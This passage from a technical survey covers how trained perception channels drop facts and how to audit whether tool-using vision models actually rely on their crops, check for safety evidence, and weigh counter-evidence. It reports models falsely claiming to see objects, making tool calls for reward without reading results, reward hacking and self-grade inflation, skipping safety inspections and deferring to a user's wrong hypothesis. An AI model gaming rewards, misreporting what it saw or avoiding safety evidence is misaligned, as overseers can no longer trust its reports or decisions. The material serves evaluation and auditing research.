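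Critics attacked other assumptions. *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a commentary published by the Psychonomic Society, objects that the simulations confuse perception with behaviour, because what a simulated organism sees is equivalent to what it does. The theory's defenders reply in *Exploring the interface theory of perception* that they covered every possible definition of accurate perception and that none could compete with percepts sufficiently tuned to fitness. Angelucci, Fano and colleagues argue in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception?* that the model neglects changes in the environment, and that a partly realist strategy wins once the environment can change.

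The psychologist Barton Anderson pointed out that an animal that has to keep its salt level within bounds needs to know whether the level is too high or too low, because the remedies are opposite. If it perceives only how good or bad the level is, it can't tell which remedy it needs. This point applies directly to engineered systems.

### Many goals and one fixed way of seeing

These models gave the agent only one goal. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) keeps the evolutionary set-up but gives the agent more than one goal. A resource comes in 11 amounts, and the agent perceives each amount as either red or green. Berke and colleagues call a perception veridical, or accurate, if it preserves the order of the amounts, so that every amount of one colour is smaller than every amount of the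 other. A perception that makes the three smallest amounts red, the next five green and the three largest red is not accurate, though it suits a goal for which middling amounts are best.

Each simulation started with 1,000 agents whose colours were random, and about 99% of the possible perceptions were inaccurate. Agents played 100 rounds per generation. Each round offered between 2 and 11 of the amounts and had one randomly drawn goal, a curve giving the payoff for each amount. Berke and colleagues excluded curves that only rise or only fall, because those trivially favour accurate perception. The agent knew the goal and worked out which colour had the higher expected payoff, so its actions could change with the goal, but its colours could not. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, and each of the 11 colours had a 0.001 chance of flipping in each offspring.

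Berke and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of goals. With one goal, the most common perception in the final generation was accurate in 8% of runs, mostly because the best amounts happened to lie towards one end. This share rose to 12% with five goals, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

A developer may not need the hundreds of training goals those figures could suggest, because many of the randomly drawn curves resembled each other. In a second experiment, Berke and colleagues used only two goals and varied the overlap between their curves. Accurate perception won in about 10% of runs when the curves were almost identical, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and 100% when they overlapped by about a tenth, a higher rate than with a hundred similar goals.

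Even the accurate perceptions lose most of the information about the amount. The most common perceptions with 2,000 goals split the 11 amounts into a lower and an upper half, which carries 0.99 of the 3.46 bits needed to identify the amount. The inaccurate three-five-three pattern also splits the amounts into groups of five and six, so it carries the same 0.99 bits. As in the four-state world, only the distinction that survived changed.

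The result also depends on conditions that a designer can check. Perception must stay the same when the goal changes, since otherwise the agent could distort the world differently for each goal. An image encoder that many tasks share unchanged meets this condition, but a tool that crops an image after reading the question does not. Berke and colleagues add that the goals must far outnumber the dimensions the agent can perceive, since otherwise the agent could devote each dimension to one or a few goals. Similar amounts must also have similar payoffs, or the agent gains nothing by preserving their order.

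### What the mathematics guarantees

In 2012 Donald Hoffman and Manish Singh, who developed the interface theory, acknowledged that perception might have to serve many goals. They saw no reason why this should make perception accurate, but said the question would stay open until someone built detailed mathematical models. *Between Interface and Truth* (Dalla Riva, 2026) provides one such model.

The central quantity is a distance between two states of the world, which measures how differently the tasks treat them. If f(w) is the correct value for state w on task f, then

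σ²(w₁, w₂) = E[ (f(w₁) − f(w₂))² ]

where the average runs over tasks, weighted by how often each occurs. If no task ever needs different values for two states, their distance is zero. An encoding puts states into cells, and its expected squared error, when the best possible estimate follows, is

R = ½ Σ_C (1/π(C)) Σ π(w₁) π(w₂) σ²(w₁, w₂)

where π is the probability of a state or cell and the inner sum runs over all pairs of states in cell C. Each pair that the encoding merges adds to the error in proportion to its distance.

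In the four-state world, suppose 99% of episodes require the first bit and 1% require the second. The distance between 00 and 10 is then 0.99, and the distance between 00 and 01 is 0.01. Grouping states by the first bit gives an error of 0.0025, and grouping them by the second gives 0.2475. A channel with only two categories should therefore keep the first bit, while one with four can keep both and reduce the error to zero.

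Dalla Riva proves that the error is zero exactly when the encoding merges only states at distance zero. This requires at least as many percepts as there are groups of states that the tasks distinguish. Adding a task can increase the number of groups but never reduce it. With too few percepts, the best encoding is the partition that minimises R, so it merges the states that the tasks distinguish least often or least sharply.

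The theorem specifies which distinctions an error-free channel must keep. The channel may keep or drop the rest, because keeping them adds no loss in this model. The theorem also does not quite prove what Berke and colleagues found. They asked whether perception preserves order, while Dalla Riva's measure depends only on which states share a percept. With 11 amounts and two colours, every encoding merges amounts that some task distinguishes, and the theorem shows only that the best encoding is the partition with the smallest loss.

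The paper also shows that evolutionary selection leads to the best encoding that mutations can reach, which may not be the best overall. Dalla Riva notes that the results about the best encoding hold for any search method, but that a proof for neural networks trained by gradient descent would need different mathematics.

The simulations show that a system can have a low error without perceiving accurately. Dalla Riva evolved encodings of 11 states with 11 percepts available, under six families of tasks. In one family about 63% of the final encodings distinguished every state, in another about 17%, and in the other four almost none. Yet the average error was nearly the same in all six, and if anything highest in the family with the most accurate encodings. When tasks barely distinguished two states, merging those states did so little harm that selection could not remove the merged encodings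 faster than mutation produced them. The distance the tasks put between the two most similar states predicted accuracy, while the number of tasks per generation made little difference within a family. Random noise in training may well have a similar effect on facts that matter only slightly, though these simulations did not test that.

### Eyes that evolve with their task

A designer can let the objective shape the sensor itself. In *What if eye...?*, Tiwary, Young and colleagues (2025) evolved the eyes of simulated agents while the agents learned to use them. An outer loop changed the number of eyes, their positions and the number of light receptors in each. For every design, an inner loop trained a new neural network by reinforcement learning, and designs survived based on the networks' scores. All populations started with variations on a single eye with one receptor.

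One group of agents had to get through a maze quickly without hitting the walls. After 50 generations, most of them had seven eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each. Another group had to tell food from similar-looking poison, which differed only in the rotation of a fine pattern on a sphere. This group ended with two forward-facing eyes of 225 receptors each. The researchers built in part of this difference by letting the maze agents add receptors only along a horizontal line. But selection produced the widely spread eyes in the maze task and the concentrated forward vision in the food task.

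The maze agents' eyes would probably be little help in telling food from poison, however good the network behind them. Tiwary and colleagues varied sharpness of vision and network size separately and found that a larger network could not overcome the limit that poor vision set on performance. The food task also needed notably sharper vision than the maze.

For the maze, though, this is good design. The maze agents needed 28 receptors in total, while the food-finding agents needed 450. Giving the maze agents the food-finding design would have meant 16 times as many receptors, all of them looking forward. A small sensor, a short note, a narrow data link or any other limited channel can still support good performance by dropping irrelevant facts. In the four-state world, a one-bit channel that faithfully reported the second bit would leave the agent guessing at its task.

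A demanding task can also make a sensor more accurate. In another experiment, Tiwary and colleagues fixed every part of the food-finding eyes except the pupil, which shrank almost to a pinhole. This sharpened the image but left it dark and noisy. From generation 30 they also allowed material that bends light. Performance dipped at first, but the material gradually evolved into a focusing lens, and the pupil widened again. Image quality improved because the agents could not find food without it, even though the researchers did not reward it directly.

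Tiwary and colleagues gave each agent one task at a time, and they point out that animals have to solve many tasks with the same eyes. Their experiments therefore show the specialised extreme and do not test whether a mixture of tasks would produce a more general eye.

### World models that predict only value

The same reasoning applies to a *world model*, the part of some AI systems that predicts what will happen after each possible action. Some developers train it to predict the next observation in full, while others train it to predict only quantities that help choose an action, such as the reward and the *value* (the total future reward the system expects). DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero takes the second approach. Its model learns to predict rewards, values and promising moves, and its training doesn't require it to be able to reproduce the board.

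In Dalla Riva's terms, the prediction targets are the tasks, so the model can merge any two situations in which every target has the same value. For example, the robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching a part from the left or right shelf. If the model has to predict only the value of the current situation under the best action, it can merge "part on the left" and "part on the right", because both have value 1. It would then represent that success was possible but not which way to reach, much as with Anderson's animal and its salt level. If the model must also predict the reward after each action, merging the two situations causes prediction errors, because reaching left gives 1 in one and 0 in the other.

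If the reward doesn't depend on people, a person standing at the door changes neither prediction. A safety check that later looks for people in the model's internal state may find nothing, even if the model predicts reward perfectly.

### When to expect a fact to be lost

To predict whether a trained channel will keep a fact that an operator or auditor might need later, a developer can compare two situations that differ only in that fact and ask whether any training goal would ever require different responses to them. If so, the developer can estimate how often that would happen and how much reward the system would lose by treating the two situations alike.

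| What training asks of the fact | What to expect |
|---|---|
| It often changes the best response, and the channel has room | The channel keeps it |
| It changes the best response rarely or slightly | The channel loses it if space is short or bits are costly |
| It never changes the best response, and space is short or bits are costly | The channel loses it |
| It never changes the best response, but carrying it is free | It may survive, but training does nothing to protect it |

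When the objective includes an explicit penalty per bit, the middle rows can be calculated. Suppose a person is at the door in 1% of episodes, and ignoring them loses an average of 0.2 points each time. Knowing about them is then worth 0.002 points per episode. Because a person is so rarely there, a signal that one is present carries only about 0.08 bits on average, so it is worth keeping as long as the penalty is less than about 0.025 points per bit. If the channel has a fixed capacity instead, the ratio of value to bits gives a rough ranking of which facts it will drop first, starting with the lowest.

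Training a channel on several goals protects a fact from being dropped only if at least one goal depends on that fact and the channel cannot readjust for each goal. This is one reason to train on varied tasks, and the results of Berke and colleagues suggest choosing a few very different tasks over many similar ones.

The rule describes the best channel for an objective, but training may not produce it. A system can lose facts that its task needs, as in the earlier shelf example. It can also keep facts that its task does not need, for instance when it starts from an encoder that someone else trained for broader purposes.

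A dropped fact can also seem present because it correlates with one that the channel kept. In one version of the territory game, Mark and colleagues added water to each territory, but the simple agent still saw only food. The more closely the amounts of food and water were correlated, the better the agent did, as if it had also received information about water. An auditor's readout of a dropped fact would succeed for the same reason, and would start to fail when the correlation changed. Testing the readout on cases where the correlation doesn't hold, such as a territory with plenty of food and no water, shows whether the channel carries the fact itself.

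## Testing whether what the system looks at affects its answer

Even when a readout shows that a channel still carries a fact, a system can request an observation, receive it intact, and then answer without using it. This is one form of the detached content described earlier, and a log of what the system looked at does not reveal it. The direct test is to replace the real observation with a counterfactual one and see whether the answer changes.

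The best-studied case is models that crop and zoom into images. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, has to shrink a large photo to fit its input, and this makes small details unreadable. *ViRA* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detail 50 pixels wide in a 45-megapixel photo, which is about 15 pixels wide when it reaches Claude Haiku 5.5. A crop-and-zoom model can request part of the original photo, receive it enlarged as a new image, and repeat this before it answers. With each request the model chooses what to observe, and a tester can replace the image it receives.

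### Three routes to an answer

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, audited six open models of this kind. They start from a causal graph that links the image and question, the tool action, the returned crop and the answer. It contains three routes:

- image and question → answer
- image and question → action → crop → answer
- image and question → action → answer

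On the direct route, the model answers from the whole photo. On the route designers want, it uses what the crop shows. On the shortcut route, making the zoom call changes the answer regardless of what the crop shows. For example, a model may become more confident in its first guess simply because it has zoomed. All three routes can produce correct answers, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them.

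### Removing the tool and replacing its crops

Wang and colleagues first removed the tool. They changed the prompt so that the model had to answer from the whole image, and kept its weights and settings the same. They then restored the tool but replaced every crop the model requested with one of the same shape from a random part of the same image. These are the results for three of the models on V*, a benchmark of 191 multiple-choice questions about small details in photos:

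| Accuracy on V* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 83.3% | 87.8% | 91.1% |
| Without the tool | 83.3% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| With random crops | 83.8% | 23.6% | 30.4% |
| With random crops and a forced final answer | Not needed | 36.6% | 73.0% |

Random crops raised DeepEyes's accuracy by 0.5 points, or one more correct answer out of 191. In one example, the researchers asked DeepEyes what a glove was made of and returned an image of pure noise. DeepEyes still wrote that the glove was blue, with a smooth texture that matched rubber.

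Mini-o3, trained from the same base model as DeepEyes, lost 64.2 points. When a crop did not match its request, it often tried again, so its average rose from 2.1 to 9.1 calls per question. About 85% of its runs reached the limit of 12 calls, and a run that ended there without an answer counted as wrong. When the researchers forced the model to answer at the limit, it recovered 13 of the lost points.

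Mini-o3 scores 82.3% on this benchmark with no crops at all, so the tool adds only 5.5 points. Most of the remaining loss of 51.2 points probably comes from the effect of wrong crops on its later reasoning. The test clearly shows that Mini-o3 responds to its crops, but greatly overstates how much it needs them.

The result also depends on the choice of substitute. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 60.7 points with random crops but only 29.3 with black images. In one run, it treated the black image as a technical fault and returned to the original photo. Random crops are harder to dismiss because they look like something the tool might return.

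### Replacing one crop

To measure what a single crop contributes, Wang and colleagues hold everything before it fixed. They stop the model at a chosen point, add the marker that opens its final answer, and read the probabilities it assigns to the answer options. The correct answer's lead is

g = P(correct option) − P(most likely wrong option)

They read this lead before the call, after the real crop, and after a random crop returned for the same call. The *Visual Evidence Gain*, or VEG, is the rise after the real crop minus the rise after the random one:

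VEG = (g_real − g_before) − (g_random − g_before) = g_real − g_random

The model's earlier text and tool request are identical in both cases, so the effect of making the call cancels out. The researchers average over three random crops for each real one.

For DeepEyes, the lead rises by an average of 0.412 after a real crop and 0.359 after an irrelevant one. Its VEG is therefore 0.412 − 0.359 = 0.053, and about 87% of the apparent gain does not come from the picture. For Mini-o3, the lead rises by 0.113 and 0.051, so about 45% of the gain does not come from the picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, it rises by 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the gain comes from the picture.

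Wang and colleagues attribute the rise after an irrelevant crop to the tool call itself. Part of the rise may come from how it is measured, because the first measurement makes the model answer when it was about to use the tool. The subtraction removes the rise whatever its cause.

Models with similar mean VEG can differ greatly in how VEG is distributed across their calls. Mini-o3's mean VEG is 0.063, only slightly higher than DeepEyes', but 81% of DeepEyes' calls have a VEG within 0.01 of zero, compared with 29% of Mini-o3's. Mini-o3's early calls are useful, but its later calls lower its average, with mean VEG falling from 0.104 on the first call to 0.011 from the fourth call on.

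A VEG near zero can also mean that the model had little left to gain. Qwen3-VL-8B's lead was already above 0.95 before 64% of its calls, and its mean VEG on the remaining calls was 0.55.

### Sorting whole runs

Wang and colleagues use these measurements to sort runs into four groups. A run counts as "calling without looking" if the lead exceeds 0.95 before the first call, or if every crop in the run has a VEG below 0.01. It counts as "looking without planning" if at least one crop helps but the model keeps calling after its lead has passed 0.95, or uses up its calls. They call the remaining runs with tool calls "calibrated".

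| Share of runs on V* | DeepEyes | Mini-o3 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call | 19.4% | 10.5% | 5.2% |
| Calling without looking | 72.8% | 34.6% | 70.7% |
| Looking without planning | 0.0% | 9.9% | 3.1% |
| Calibrated | 7.9% | 45.0% | 20.9% |

The calibrated runs account for most of the tool's benefit. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they made up a fifth of the runs, and the tool raised accuracy on them by 36.2 points while slightly lowering it on the others. An independent check also supports the grouping. The model had written its final answer before the first call in about 58% of the runs that called the tool without looking, compared with 28% of the calibrated runs.

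But the label "calling without looking" covers several situations. DeepEyes and Qwen3-VL-8B have almost the same share of runs in this group, although random crops ruin Qwen3-VL-8B's answers and leave DeepEyes' unchanged. Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's runs are in this group because it was already confident of the correct answer, so the call was unnecessary. A run whose only crop moves the model from the right answer to a wrong one is also in this group, because its VEG is negative, even though the model used the picture. An auditor who wants to know whether a model looks, rather than whether looking helps, should use the absolute value of VEG.

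VEG also covers only the crops a model requests, so it would not detect a model that reads all of them but never requests one that could contradict its first guess.

### Checking what a model reports seeing

A simpler test compares the model's description of a crop with the crop itself. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced the first crop on V* questions with one that either showed the object in question or did not, then checked whether the model's next message reported seeing the object.

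DeepEyes reported the object as present in 98.8% of the crops that did not contain it. It also nearly always reported the object when it was there, so its overall accuracy was 50%, no better than always answering yes. A model called PixelReasoner made the same false report in 56.9% of cases.

CodeV, whose developers rewarded it for cropping the right region, had the opposite fault. It almost never reported an absent object, but it denied seeing the object in 87.9% of the crops that showed it. In one example, it zoomed in on the right region, denied that the object was there, zoomed again and still answered correctly. Rewarding the model for cropping the right region evidently did not teach it to read what the crop showed.

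This test checks the model's report, which may differ from what drives its answer. Lin and colleagues describe a photo of a woman holding up a TV remote as if taking a picture with it. The model DeepEyes zoomed in on the whole remote and wrote that the image confirmed she was holding a smartphone. When they gave it the same crop in a new conversation, it answered "TV remote". The model could therefore identify the remote from the crop, but something in the earlier conversation, probably its first guess, led it to report a smartphone.

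### Whether outcome-only reward is the cause

Wang and colleagues suggest that both failures come from outcome-only reward, which depends only on the final answer. A correct answer earns the same reward whether or not the model read the crop, and whether or not it needed to make the call.

They present this as a hypothesis. The models they audited differ in their data, tools and training methods, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of the reward. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *FaithEyes* that DeepEyes also earned a bonus whenever it combined a correct answer with a tool call, so it is not a clean example of outcome-only reward. The bonus rewards these calls even when the model ignores the crops they produce.

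Zhao and colleagues propose that training on questions a model can answer without zooming is another cause. They repeated DeepEyes' training run and tested the model during it. The rate at which the model reported seeing the object in crops that didn't contain it rose from 51.7% to 100%. Over the same period, its accuracy on V* without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, so it needed the crops less.

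Training with a tool can therefore improve a model mostly for reasons unrelated to the tool. According to Wang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues (2026) also concluded that most of the improvement comes from the model's own learning, not from mastery of the tool. A rising benchmark score during tool training is weak evidence that the model has learned to look.

Zhao and colleagues then trained their own model, FaithTWI, on questions selected to keep zooming useful. At intervals, they tested the current model with the whole image alone and with the correct crop added, and kept only the questions on which the crop improved accuracy. The reward covered correct answers and proper formatting, with a bonus for answering correctly without the tool when the model could do so reliably. The reward did not depend on what the crops contained, yet for 94.5% of crops, the finished model correctly reported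 whether the object was present.

This counts against a strong version of the outcome-only hypothesis. Even when the researchers removed both the selection and the bonus, leaving a reward for only answers and formatting, the figure was 91.9%. A short supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with about 1,000 worked examples, mattered far more. Some examples showed the model recovering after a crop had missed its target. Without that stage, the trained model reported seeing the object in 96.3% of crops that lacked it. Outcome-only reward may mostly preserve the habits a model starts with, good or bad.

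Matched training runs could separate these explanations. Researchers would start every run from the same model, with the same tool and number of steps, and change only the reward. One version would reward correct answers, another would add a bonus for any tool call, and another would add a bonus for useful crops. They would run all three versions on questions that require zooming and on questions that do not.

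If the reward is the main cause, models rewarded only for answers should ignore more crops than models rewarded for useful crops, even when the questions require zooming. If the questions are the main cause, models rewarded only for answers should ignore crops mostly when zooming is unnecessary. Each of the six combinations would need several runs because results vary by chance. The final test should also use a different measure from the one in the reward, since a model could otherwise score well by learning to satisfy that measure.

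### Rewarding useful crops

Several methods published in 2026 no longer rely on the final reward alone to train the choice of crops. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) replaces the shared return G in the earlier gradient formulas with a score for the individual crop, but only for the words that specify that crop.

To do this, it stops a run just before an uncertain zoom and has the model choose several different crops from that point. A separate model, which is given the correct answer, rates each crop 1 for enough evidence, 0 for some and −1 for not enough. Training then favours the crops that scored above their group's average. It can therefore reward a good crop even if the model later misreads it, and it no longer rewards a bad crop just because the model guessed the right answer.

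The paper compares this with ordinary training on the same data and base model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 92.7% on V*, and from 77.8% to 80.8% on the harder HR-Bench 8K, which uses larger images. The gain on V* was five questions. The paper did not swap any crops, so these figures do not show whether the model relied on its crops more than before.

*FaithEyes* scales a reward by the share of a run's tool calls that both work and return a helpful image. If a model makes four calls, one of which fails and one of which returns an irrelevant crop, it earns half of this reward. Removing only this scaling reduced the share of correct runs on HR-Bench 8K with at least one helpful crop from 53.1% to 9.8%. Average accuracy across three perception benchmarks fell only from 79.4% to 78.1%. This is good evidence that the reward affects which crops a model requests, and that accuracy barely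 reflects the difference. But a crop counts as "helpful" here if it shows what the question asks about, and the answer may still not depend on it.

The FaithEyes model also judges its own crops during training, and its verdicts help determine its reward. This resembles Africa and Ting's self-grading set-up, in which models inflated their own grades. A separate, larger model produced the figures above, which makes them more trustworthy. Still, accuracy fell when the researchers gave the tool reward too much weight, and they suggest that the model was sacrificing correct answers to make tool calls that the judge rated highly.

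*S1-VL* (2026), a report on a model for scientific images by ScienceOne AI, describes a critical case of reward hacking during training. ScienceOne AI traced it to a badly designed original reward formula. The reward that the report sets out for this stage of training gives properly formatted runs

R = 0.5 × correct answer + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × efficient tool use + 0.1 × any tool use

Half of the consistency score depends on whether the last crop contains enough information to answer the question. According to the report, a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to zero. Without that condition, a model could earn 0.5 for a wrong answer by making one call with a good crop and reasoning consistently towards the wrong conclusion. Even with the condition, a model that already knows the answer earns 0.2 more for making exactly one call than for making none, whether or not it reads the result.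 Designers can check for this problem before adding a tool bonus by calculating what a model would earn for a call whose result it ignores.

Lin and colleagues train on *contrast sets*, without judging crops. A contrast set contains versions of one photo that differ only in a small region and have different correct answers. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote, depending on the version, and the question is what she is holding. A model that always answers "smartphone" is right on only one version, so it never solves the set.

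A model is unlikely to solve these sets without reading the region that differs. If it does not read that region, its answers follow the same probabilities on all three versions. The probabilities of the three different correct answers then add up to at most 1, so the chance of getting all three right is at most ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓, or about 3.7%. Claude Haiku 5.5, with a zoom tool and maximum thinking, solved 63.3% of the 762 edited sets in the researchers' benchmark. It clearly reads many of these details, though a failed set does not show whether the model looked in the wrong place or misread what it found.

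In training, their method compares each answer only with other attempts on the same version, and multiplies the result by a weight:

credit = (1 + 0.5w) × (c − c̄)

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, c̄ is the average c of the other attempts on that version, and w is the product of the model's accuracies on the other versions. If the model always answers "smartphone", every attempt on a given version scores the same, so c − c̄ is zero and training does not reinforce the guess. If training instead compared attempts across all three versions, the guess would score above average on the original photo, and training would reinforce it.

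With the same data and reward, this method solved 63.3% of the sets at maximum resolution, compared with 59.3% for standard training on each version separately. When the researchers removed the weight, the model's last zoom covered the object just as often, but its accuracy in reading the altered objects fell by about 5 points at a resolution of one megapixel. The gain therefore came from reading objects more accurately rather than finding them more often. However, standard training did better at the two lowest resolutions.

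The untrained base model solved 34.6% of the sets with the same tool. Standard training, which rewards only the answer, therefore produced about 25 of the 29 points of improvement. Lin and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinary photos alone, so some of this gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. But the result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that outcome-only reward can work when the questions and the model's initial behavior are suitable.

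### Text tools and the access each test needs

The same tests can work for tools that return text, if the tester can build a suitable substitute. For a tool that reads the text in an image, Wang and colleagues suggest returning text from another region, or nothing. A tester could give a search assistant the results of a different query, or a coding agent the error message from another failed test. Wang and colleagues did not test such tools and do not assume that the same patterns hold.

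An unrelated result may make the agent call the tool repeatedly, as it did with Mini-o3, so the tester should limit the number of calls and force a final answer. A subtler substitute changes only the fact that matters, such as the line number in an error message. If the agent still edits the original line, it did not rely on the message for that fact. But it may have found the line by reading the code, so this result does not show that it ignored the message.

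Lin and colleagues address this problem with a text version of their contrast sets. They take questions about known facts and replace the answer in the accompanying passage, so a model that relies on memory gets the altered versions wrong. Their base model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the original fact for only 2.4% of the altered passages, but it answered all three versions correctly in just 58.6% of sets. Their training method raised the share of fully correct sets to 81.9%. Training without the weight raised it to 81.0%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

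| Test | What the tester needs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the tool | Control of the prompt and tools | Cannot separate the effect of the observation from that of the call |
| Replace every result | Control of what the tool returns | Wrong results can do harm that missing ones would not |
| Replace one result and compare the leads | The same control, a fixed earlier transcript, token probabilities and the correct answer | Measures only the immediate effect |
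| Compare the model's report with the result | Control of what the tool returns, and the model's next message | The report may not match what drives the answer |
| Contrast set | Control of the inputs | Matched versions take work to build |

For free-form answers, Wang and colleagues replace the lead with the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer. This average has no fixed scale, so they do not reuse the thresholds of 0.95 and 0.01.

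Companies often do not reveal token probabilities, and outsiders cannot replace the results of tools that a company runs internally. But Lin and colleagues supplied their own zoom tool to two proprietary models through the companies' programming interfaces. A tester who supplies the tool controls what it returns, and so can replace every result even for these models.

If the interface also lets the tester resume from a fixed transcript, the tester can estimate the missing probabilities by repeated sampling. The tester draws many answers after the real result and many after the substitute, then compares how often each group is correct. With 200 answers per group, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.05, which is enough to detect a strong effect. Reducing it to 0.005 to measure effects near the audit's threshold of 0.01 could take 20,000 answers per group for every call tested.

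## Testing whether the system looks for evidence against its own plan

A tester has to measure separately whether a system would request evidence that could prove it wrong and how it responds to evidence it receives. Replacing an observation tests only how the system responds.

### Offering evidence without revealing it

The tester first tells the system that relevant evidence may exist, without revealing it, and records whether the system looks for it. The tester then reveals the evidence and records how the system responds. An evaluation that puts a known defect in the prompt tests only the response, so a system that never looks for defects can still pass.

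*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) introduces SAFE, a benchmark built around these two steps. In one scenario, the model plays a clinical director who must decide whether to launch an AI system for emergency triage. It can launch at once or first inspect a validation report. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and a cancelled one earns nothing. The 900 scenarios combine five fields of work, three probabilities of a problem (10%, 40% and 70%), four levels of severity, five penalties for inspecting and three ways of presenting the evidence. A smaller follow-up experiment used 50 scenarios to separate the reasons for not inspecting.

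| Share of runs in which the model inspected | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, named report on offer | 68.4% | 48.3% | 96.3% | 72.3% |
| Follow-up, free inspection | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow-up, inspection costs 60 points | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Follow-up, free, but the model must fix any problem, which may cancel the project | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

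Skipping the inspection is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a problem exists with probability p and always makes the launch fail unless the model finds it. Launching without inspecting scores 100(1 − p) − 150p on average, while inspecting first, which deducts c points, scores 100(1 − p) − c. Inspecting is better only if c is less than 150p, which is 15 points when p is 10% and 105 points when p is 70%.

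The models' choices fitted this calculation poorly. Increasing the probability from 10% to 70% raised any model's inspection rate by at most 21 percentage points. Severity had a much larger effect, raising o3's inspection rate from 15% to 89%. Opus inspected 85% of the time even when the prompt described past problems as documentation errors with no effect on users, so a high inspection rate alone does not show good judgement.

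Tafveez treats caution after inspection as a separate trait because Opus halted the launch after 53.0% of its inspections and o3 after 70.6%. Much of this gap probably comes from which cases each model inspected. Opus inspected far more cases with harmless problems, where launching is correct. A model that inspected at Opus's rates and halted exactly when it should would halt after about 52% of its inspections. When the finding required a halt, Opus always halted and o3 halted 88.0% of the time. A cleaner test of how models respond to findings would show the finding to every model in every scenario, whether or not the model chose to inspect.

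### Cost, payoff or a wish not to know

People sometimes avoid information because knowing would oblige them to act. The follow-up tested whether models avoid looking when they must fix any problem they find, even though looking is free and the duty threatens nothing else. This duty alone lowered inspection only to 96% for Sonnet and 86% for o3. Inspection fell further, to 90% and 40%, when the models were also told that the repairs might delay or cancel the project.

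When inspecting meant losing 60 points, the duty increased the inspection rate from 33% to 47% for GPT-5.5 and from 72% to 92% for Opus. If the avoidance came from a preference for not knowing, the duty would have lowered these rates. Tafveez therefore concludes that the points lost by looking and threats to the payoff explain most of the avoidance.

o3 is a partial exception. Removing the duty made it inspect in 64% of the 25 cases where it had skipped inspection under such a duty, compared with 8% for Sonnet and none for GPT-5.5. But the threat of cancellation lowered o3's inspection rate by 46 percentage points, while the duty alone lowered it by only 14, so the payoff was the larger influence on o3 too.

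The models' explanations for skipping never treated ignorance as an advantage, but they were a poor guide to what changed the models' choices, so asking for reasons would not have settled this. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem in cases that Sonnet had skipped, Sonnet mentioned the increase in over 90% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30%. Replacing vague background records with a named report that might exist changed between 48% and 80% of selected decisions, but models often didn't mention it.

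### Following counter-evidence through a search

SAFE alerts the model that there is something to inspect. In an open search, the model must write its own query, and it can lose counter-evidence at several points. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models in 1,000 fictional worlds, each made up of 19 to 29 short documents. Because the facts were invented, the models could not rely on memory, and the researchers knew which answer each document supported.

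In one experiment, a user asked a model who wrote a fictional work. Three firsthand records named the real author, and three later ones named somebody else. In half of the runs, the user also said they believed the wrong person was the author and asked the model to check. The researchers recorded whether a document naming the real author appeared in the search results, whether the model opened it, and whether the final answer was correct.

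| Without → with the wrong hypothesis | Accuracy lost (points) | Runs that retrieved counter-evidence | Share of those that opened it | Wrong answer after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 100% → 96% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 77% → 39% | 2% → 6% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 100% → 98% | 1% → 25% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 99% → 90% | 23% → 45% |
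| Claude Opus 5 | None detected | 77.0% → 79.0% | 99% → 97% | 0% → 0% |

Sol and Qwen3-Next had similar accuracy but failed at different steps. Sol's searches retrieved counter-evidence 41 points less often, but whenever it opened such a document, it avoided the wrong answer. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the evidence but didn't open it. GLM-5 opened it but still often gave the user's answer.

Xiao and Yu then added an instruction to search for evidence against the leading hypothesis. Sol opened counter-evidence 39.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 40 points. GLM-5 opened counter-evidence hardly any more often, but its accuracy still rose by 30.1 points. The instruction probably helped it weigh what it was already reading. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7 points more often and became 10.5 points less accurate.

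More reading can do little to help a model that goes wrong after it has read the evidence. The instruction may also mislead a model that has already reached the right answer, because evidence against that answer supports the wrong one, and each of these worlds contained three documents with such evidence. Xiao and Yu call these trials exploratory and leave open whether matching the instruction to the point where the model fails would work in general.

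The user supplied the wrong hypothesis, so the losses could reflect deference to the user as much as a search for confirmation. The search tool also matched keywords, so repeating the user's words would have favoured documents about the wrong person. The share of Sol's queries containing the suggested name rose from 15% to 68%. When models stated their own hypothesis before searching, the only detected change was a 9.5-point gain for GLM-5, but a guess about an invented author is a weak commitment.

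Work already done had a clearer effect on some models. The researchers gave models a record of ten search steps down a dead end and measured how often they later switched to a productive line of search. Qwen3-Next switched in 23.5% of runs after the dead end, compared with 87% after a neutral record of the same length. Seven other models switched between 3.6 and 17.4 percentage points less often after the dead end, and MiniMax was unaffected. Describing the work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference.

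### Choosing tests that could fail

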